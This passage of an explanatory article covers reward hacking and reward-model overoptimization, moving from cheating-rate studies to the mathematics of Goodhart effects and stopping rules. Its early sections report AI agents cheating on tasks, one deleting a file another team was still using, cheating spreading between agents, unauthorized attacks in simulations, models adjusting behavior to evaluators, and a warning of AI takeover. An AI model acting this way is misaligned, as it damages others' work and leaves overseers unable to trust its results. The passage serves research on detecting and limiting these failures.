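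Exploitation may also affect behavior that the flawed reward never covered. Kenton and colleagues cite research published in November 2025, in which Anthropic observed that reward hacking can lead to emergent misalignment, meaning misbehavior beyond the exploit itself. Wang and colleagues propose a mechanism. A model that learns shortcuts may come to treat the evaluator as separate from the task, and this habit can carry over to deception and other ways of gaming oversight. In the DeepMind experiment, exploits spread to new mathematics problems but not to new kinds of misbehavior, so it supports only the first part of this account.

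Cheating can also spread between agents that work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. On a new problem with no record of earlier work, the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat and 32% among agents that had seen an empty record. Exposure to the accepted cheat was the only cause of this difference, so a model's rate of cheating depends on its circumstances as well as its training.

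### Cheating rates across frontier models

In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its tests. It includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, with results for 20 models. Each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a case of cheating in which an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

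The rates below for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The other rates come from the tracker itself.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
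| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Stronger models do not always cheat more. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are among the most capable public models, but neither has one of the highest cheating rates, and the seven lowest rates all belong to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's two Gemini 4 models in the table also cheated much less than the older Gemini 3.8 Flash.

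Small differences in the table mean little. An agent that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, so a single scenario could account for the whole difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large for that, since Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated at least some of the time in 16 or more scenarios to reach 62.8%.

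The comparison cannot isolate the effect of optimization strength, because the models differ in their training data, the quality of their graders and their safeguards as well as in how much reinforcement learning they received. A developer with better graders may be able to train for longer and still get less cheating. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, a report of preliminary experiments at Anthropic by Hu, Wright and colleagues, found that training on documents that merely discuss a model's tendency to hack rewards can increase or decrease the behavior. A cleaner test would run the same scenarios on successive checkpoints from one training run, as Højmark and colleagues did for reward-seeking.

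The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found no clear relationship between capability and cheating. In the cybersecurity tests in its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model sometimes tried to cheat, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking systems outside the exercise. AISI concludes that cheating depends substantially on how developers train a model, not just on its capability. An automatic monitor counted the attempts and may have missed some. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants exploits in its tasks and detects with software when models use them, so it does not rely on human or model judges.

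Rates can still rise from one model to the next. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (September 2026) found that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorized attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. GPT-6.2 Astra's low rate in Gray Swan's tests does not show that OpenAI has since fixed this, because AISI used different scenarios and turned off the safeguards that would normally block such attacks.

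After cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, Anthropic reported that reward hacking in reinforcement learning becomes harder to reduce as models advance. Wang and colleagues likewise expect exploitation to get worse as models become more capable. Low cheating rates don't refute either view, because developers may be putting more work into preventing a problem that is getting harder. AISI adds that more capable models could do more damage even if they cheat no more often.

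### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton argued there that training gives models an incentive to get a high score rather than to genuinely help people, and that models are learning to game the grading (summarized in Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Christiano warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He put that risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*).

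There is fairly strong evidence that training favors the score over the intended behavior. In the debate experiment, the critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because the reward for winning overrode the instructions. The grader gap in the o3 run also supports this conclusion. However, following the reward can also improve behavior. When Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give wrong answers, training overrode that instruction too, and accuracy rose to about the same peak as usual.

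Gray Swan's results are the best evidence against a simple version of the warning, that better models inevitably cheat more. They are weaker evidence about what the models are trying to do, since a reward-seeking model may avoid cheating because it expects to be caught. Christiano himself said in Toronto that systems already adjust their behavior to what they believe an evaluator is looking for (reported in Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

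None of these experiments can establish the probability of a takeover, which also depends on how quickly AI advances and whether people can keep control of it. Christiano's forecast also does not require cheating rates to keep rising. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview published later that month, Patel (2026) summarizes Christiano's view that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models. Christiano doubts that any single current approach has better than even odds of controlling superintelligence. The key question is whether graders can remain reliable once models are much more capable than the graders. The debate experiment provides some small-scale evidence. Weakening the judge made exploitation faster, but letting the solver reply to the critic restored accuracy almost to the level debate had reached with the stronger judge.

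## Where the comparison with gradient-method theory fails

In the DeepMind experiment, the judge became less reliable as training went on. The theorem about fast gradient methods does not cover this case, because it assumes an oracle that is equally accurate wherever the method goes. Training on a reward model breaks several other assumptions of the theorem too:

| | Gradient method with an inexact oracle | Policy training on a frozen reward model |
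|---|---|---|
| Objective | A convex function of a point | The average proxy reward, often minus a KL penalty, as a function of a neural network's parameters |
| Error | At most $\delta$ in every answer | Small on average for responses like the training data, with no known limit elsewhere |
| Who controls the error | In the worst case, an adversary who picks a new error at every query | The reward model's training fixes the errors, and the policy's responses determine which of them matter |
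| Measure of distance | Straight-line distance from the start to a minimizer | KL divergence from the reference policy |
| Guarantee | A bound on the true shortfall after $k$ steps | None for the true reward without further assumptions |

### Errors that grow with distance

In the definition by Devolder and colleagues, $\delta$ is the same at every point. Suppose instead that a reward model's errors on the reference policy's responses are Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The inequality that Aouad and colleagues used to limit the gain in true reward also limits the policy's average error to $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ at $K$ nats from the reference policy. A policy that favors overrated responses can reach this limit. For $\sigma = 0.1$, the limit is 0.14 at 1 nat, 0.45 at 10 nats and 1.0 at 50 nats. The quantity that corresponds to $\delta$ therefore grows with distance, and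 the limit at a given distance doesn't depend on the number of updates.

A reward model can thus do well on its training data and still lead to a bad policy. Fluri, Lang and colleagues subtitled their 2025 paper "Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret", where regret is the loss in true reward. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that even unlimited data may not help. If the reward model cannot represent the true reward exactly, more data only brings it closer to the best approximation for the *reference* policy's responses, which may be a poor one for the responses the policy gives later.

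Suppose, for example, that the true reward depends only on a response's length $x$ and equals $x - x^2/4$, which peaks at $x = 2$. The reference policy's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward model can only fit a straight line. With unlimited data, the best least-squares fit is about $0.75x + 0.04$, which is within 0.05 of the true reward over that range. But the line keeps rising, and at $x = 4$ it predicts a reward of 3.04 when the true reward is zero. A line fitted to responses between 2 and 3 would have a slope of −0.25 and would push the policy back toward shorter responses.

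Their remedy refits the reward model to the old comparisons, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy is more likely to produce. This needs no new labels, but the error bound for the refitted model is proportional to the largest weight. If that weight doubles, keeping the same bound takes roughly four times as many comparisons. They therefore flattened the weights heavily in their language experiments by raising them to the power 0.001. A pair that had become $e^{100}$ times less likely would still keep about 90% of its weight.

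On the Reddit summarization task, three rounds of this method gave a 1-billion-parameter model a win rate of 73.6%, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO, according to a gold reward model. But the method also moves the reference point of the KL penalty to the latest policy at the start of each round. In a separate set of single runs, ordinary PPO reached 59.6%, PPO with only the moving reference point reached 67.5%, and the full method reached 68.6% with two rounds and 71.7% with three. Most of the gain may therefore come from the moving reference point, and less from correcting the reward model. The later experiments with periodic resets fit this explanation.

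A reward model's error does not always grow noticeably during training. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. The reward came from a judge of about 26 billion parameters that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. They calibrated the judge on 1,024 labeled answers from other models and froze it before training. The gap between its scores and the truth on the trained model's answers stayed stable over 100 training steps. The model's accuracy rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, about the same as the 76.9% reached by training with an answer key.

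The judge did worse when training used only problems that the starting model mostly failed. It gave answers to those problems an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. Its errors here depended on the choice of problems as well as on how far the policy moved. The 100 training steps may have been too few to move the policy far from its starting point.

### A frozen reward model is one wrong function

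The theorem allows errors that change from query to query, but a frozen reward model is one fixed function. When the model's score keeps rising while the true reward falls, the optimizer is correctly maximizing the wrong objective, and a more exact optimizer would not help. If the score is within $\varepsilon$ of the true reward everywhere, maximizing it perfectly gives a true reward at most $2\varepsilon$ below the best possible, regardless of the number of steps.

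A small fixed error can still change behavior completely. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, proves that changing every reward by at most $\varepsilon$ changes the best attainable long-run reward by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. But the optimal *policy* can change abruptly. Suppose a checker of final answers gives a sound derivation and a lucky guess the same score of 1. A bonus of 0.001 for brevity then makes the optimal policy always choose the shorter one. The proxy reward barely changes, but the loss in true reward can be large if developers care about the reasoning, because the proxy was never close to the true reward for such responses.

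Xu also proves that an entropy bonus prevents these jumps but lowers the policy's reward. A KL penalty has a similar effect because it makes the optimal policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. Changing each reward by at most $\varepsilon$ then changes each response's probability by at most a factor of $e^{2\varepsilon/\beta}$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this factor is 1.22 with $\beta = 0.1$ and nearly 500 million with $\beta = 0.001$.

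### When proxy and true reward part

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai et al., 2023) explains overoptimization geometrically for decision problems with finitely many states and actions. It represents a policy by its *occupancy measure* $\eta$, a list of how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Multiplying each of these frequencies by the corresponding reward and adding the results gives the policy's expected reward. The possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a flat-sided shape whose corners correspond to policies that never act at random.

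Each reward function defines a direction in this space, and optimizing it means moving as far as possible in that direction without leaving the polytope. The angle $\theta$ between the directions of the proxy and the true reward measures how much the two rewards disagree. It is zero exactly when both rank all policies the same way.

The smallest useful example has one prompt and three responses, so the polytope is a triangle. The percentages show how often the policy gives each response:

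| | Proxy reward | True reward | Start | When C disappears | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 1.0 | 0.8 | 33% | 56% | 100% |
| Response B | 0.8 | 1.0 | 33% | 44% | 0% |
| Response C | 0 | 0 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Average proxy reward | | | 0.60 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Average true reward | | | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

Steepest ascent on the proxy first moves in a straight line inside the triangle. The true reward must rise during this stage because the angle between the two rewards is 22 degrees, and any angle below 90 would be enough. When the probability of C reaches zero, the path meets an edge and has to turn. From then on, the policy can only raise the proxy by moving probability from B to A, which lowers the true reward.

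In larger problems the path may turn many times. The proxy gain per unit of distance never increases along the path, and Karwowski and colleagues show that true reward becomes more likely to fall as this gain shrinks.

They derive a stopping rule from the same picture. Suppose a step makes an angle $\psi$ with the proxy's direction. A true reward within $\theta$ of the proxy could then make an angle of up to $\psi + \theta$ with the step, and it falls if that angle exceeds 90 degrees. This is possible exactly when $\cos\psi < \sin\theta$. The developer should therefore stop at the first policy $\pi_i$ for which

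$$\frac{J(\pi_{i+1}) - J(\pi_i)}{\|\eta_{i+1} - \eta_i\|} \;<\; \sin\theta\,\|p\| ,$$

where $J$ is the expected proxy reward and $\|p\|$ is the length of the proxy's direction vector. In the example, $\sin\theta$ is 0.37. The gain per unit of distance is $1 \times \|p\|$ inside the triangle and $0.19 \times \|p\|$ along the edge, so the rule stops when C disappears, where the true reward is highest.

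The stopping rule compares proxy gain with distance moved, regardless of the number of steps. A fast optimizer and a slow one on the same path should therefore stop at the same point, provided the fast one's steps are short enough not to skip past it.

Karwowski and colleagues tested these ideas in grid worlds, random decision problems and branching trees, with 30,400 combinations of settings and proxies. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of them, so a decline is not automatic. That percentage depends on how they generated the proxies, so it does not estimate the risk for language models. The rule prevented every decline when it had the correct $\theta$.

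Stopping early can sacrifice true reward, because the rule stops when any true reward within the angle could fall, even if many others would have kept rising. If the true reward in the three-response example were identical to the proxy, stopping at the edge would give 0.91 instead of 1. In the experiments, the rule lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the type of environment. To use the rule, a developer also needs an upper limit on $\theta$ and a way to estimate occupancy measures, which would be hard to obtain given the enormous number of possible texts.

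### Neural policies are not convex problems

Expected reward is linear in the occupancy measure, so convex theory would apply if an optimizer could adjust that measure directly. In practice it adjusts a network's parameters, and the problem can stop being convex with even one parameter. Suppose a policy gives a good response, worth 1, with probability $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and otherwise a bad response, worth 0. At $z = -10$, the average reward and its gradient are both about 0.00005. An algorithm that stops whenever the gradient is small would stop here, although the policy is missing nearly all the attainable reward.

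*Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (Li, Gaur and Aggarwal, 2026) faces this problem with policies much simpler than neural networks. Its policies choose from a finite set of responses, with probabilities proportional to the exponential of a linear score. The training objective is still not convex in general, because the parameters also determine which responses the policy generates for comparison. The paper proves that its algorithm gets close to a point where the objective is nearly flat, but the policy at that point could be poor.

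The fast gradient method's $1/k^2$ rate and growing error term do not automatically carry over to such problems, because the proofs of both rely on straight lines that never rise above a convex function. The theorem therefore does not establish whether momentum makes a language model accumulate reward errors.

### Retraining makes the errors change

The comparison is closer when developers retrain the reward model on the policy's outputs, because each round then uses a somewhat different proxy with different errors, much as an inexact oracle can err differently at each query.

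*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* reports four rounds of this procedure with a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model compared pairs of the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions. The researchers then trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model and optimized the policy against it, usually with eight random seeds.

The errors did not accumulate when each reward model was trained on all comparisons so far and each round restarted from the original policy. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round. Beyond about 200 nats, the first round's gold score fell below zero, while the fourth round's stayed positive. The improvement slowed after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained.

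Using comparisons from all rounds and restarting the policy each round both helped prevent error from accumulating. Using only the newest comparisons worked less well. Averaging the reward models from all rounds gave little advantage over the latest one alone, at least at the smaller size, so their errors did not cancel like independent noise. The starting policy mattered even more. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Restarting the policy resembles the restarts that limit accumulated error in strongly convex problems, except that it discards the policy's progress and keeps what the reward model has learned.

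No theorem guarantees that repeated retraining converges. The paper gives conditions under which the reward model would converge to one that further retraining leaves unchanged. One condition is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's responses. PPO generally does not meet this condition, for the reason Xu identified.

Karwowski and colleagues prove a more favorable result for their finite problems. Their procedure obtains a better estimate of the true reward whenever the stopping rule would end training. If the estimates become arbitrarily accurate, the procedure reaches the true optimum after finitely many new estimates. Changing errors are therefore harmless in this setting if they shrink toward zero.

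Li and colleagues come closest to the theorem's worst-case oracle. They assume that the probability of one response beating another may be wrong by up to $\rho$ for every pair, in whichever direction does most harm, and that the pairs come from the current policy. For two responses, let $h$ be the difference between their values of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The DPO losses for the two possible winners, $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$ and $-\log\sigma(-\beta h)$, differ by exactly $\beta h$, so shifting the win probability by $\rho$ can add at most $\rho\beta|h|$. The worst-case objective is therefore

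$$\text{ordinary loss} \;+\; \rho\,\beta\;\mathbb{E}\,|h| .$$

The extra term is zero at the reference policy and tends to grow as the policy moves away from it. A worst-case error of fixed size therefore does more harm at a greater distance, but the harm does not depend on how many updates it took to get there.

Li and colleagues tested the objective on a small artificial problem with 12 responses per prompt and a policy with seven parameters. With $\rho = 0.075$, the robust method reduced the average $|h|$ from 0.49 to 0.0025 and the worst-case loss from 0.6960 to 0.6932. The loss under the correct preferences rose slightly, from 0.6923 to 0.6931. A policy identical to the reference policy has a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.6931$, so the method achieved its robustness by staying almost exactly at the reference policy. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a method can allow for errors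 of this kind and still improve the policy much.

### Speed and late checks

Faster optimization can do harm even if the true reward depends only on distance. As an illustration, suppose the true reward at $K$ nats is $\sqrt{K} - 0.1K$, whatever the speed. This curve has the same shape as the one that Gao and colleagues fitted for best-of-$n$. It peaks at $K = 25$, with a value of 2.5. A developer trains with three optimizers that move the policy 1, 2 and 3 nats per update, and first checks its quality after 20 updates:

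| Nats per update | Distance at the first check | True reward found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2.47 |
| 2 | 40 | 2.32 |
| 3 | 60 | 1.75 |

The two faster runs passed the best policy, but nobody measured its true reward. Speed did harm only because the developer scheduled the check by number of updates. If the developer had checked every 10 nats instead, they would have found a true reward of about 2.48 at 30 nats with any of the three optimizers. Each check requires measuring the true reward, though.

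When the reward model is retrained on a schedule, a faster optimizer also moves the policy further before the next correction. But more frequent retraining is not always better. When Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama retrained after every 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 samples, the longest interval gave the highest gold score at a given KL divergence. They reset PPO's value estimates at each retraining, and suspect that the shorter intervals left too little time to relearn them.

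Checking late matters least if the developer has saved earlier versions of the policy and can return to one. The runs that continued from an overoptimized policy suggest that retraining the reward model alone may not undo the damage.
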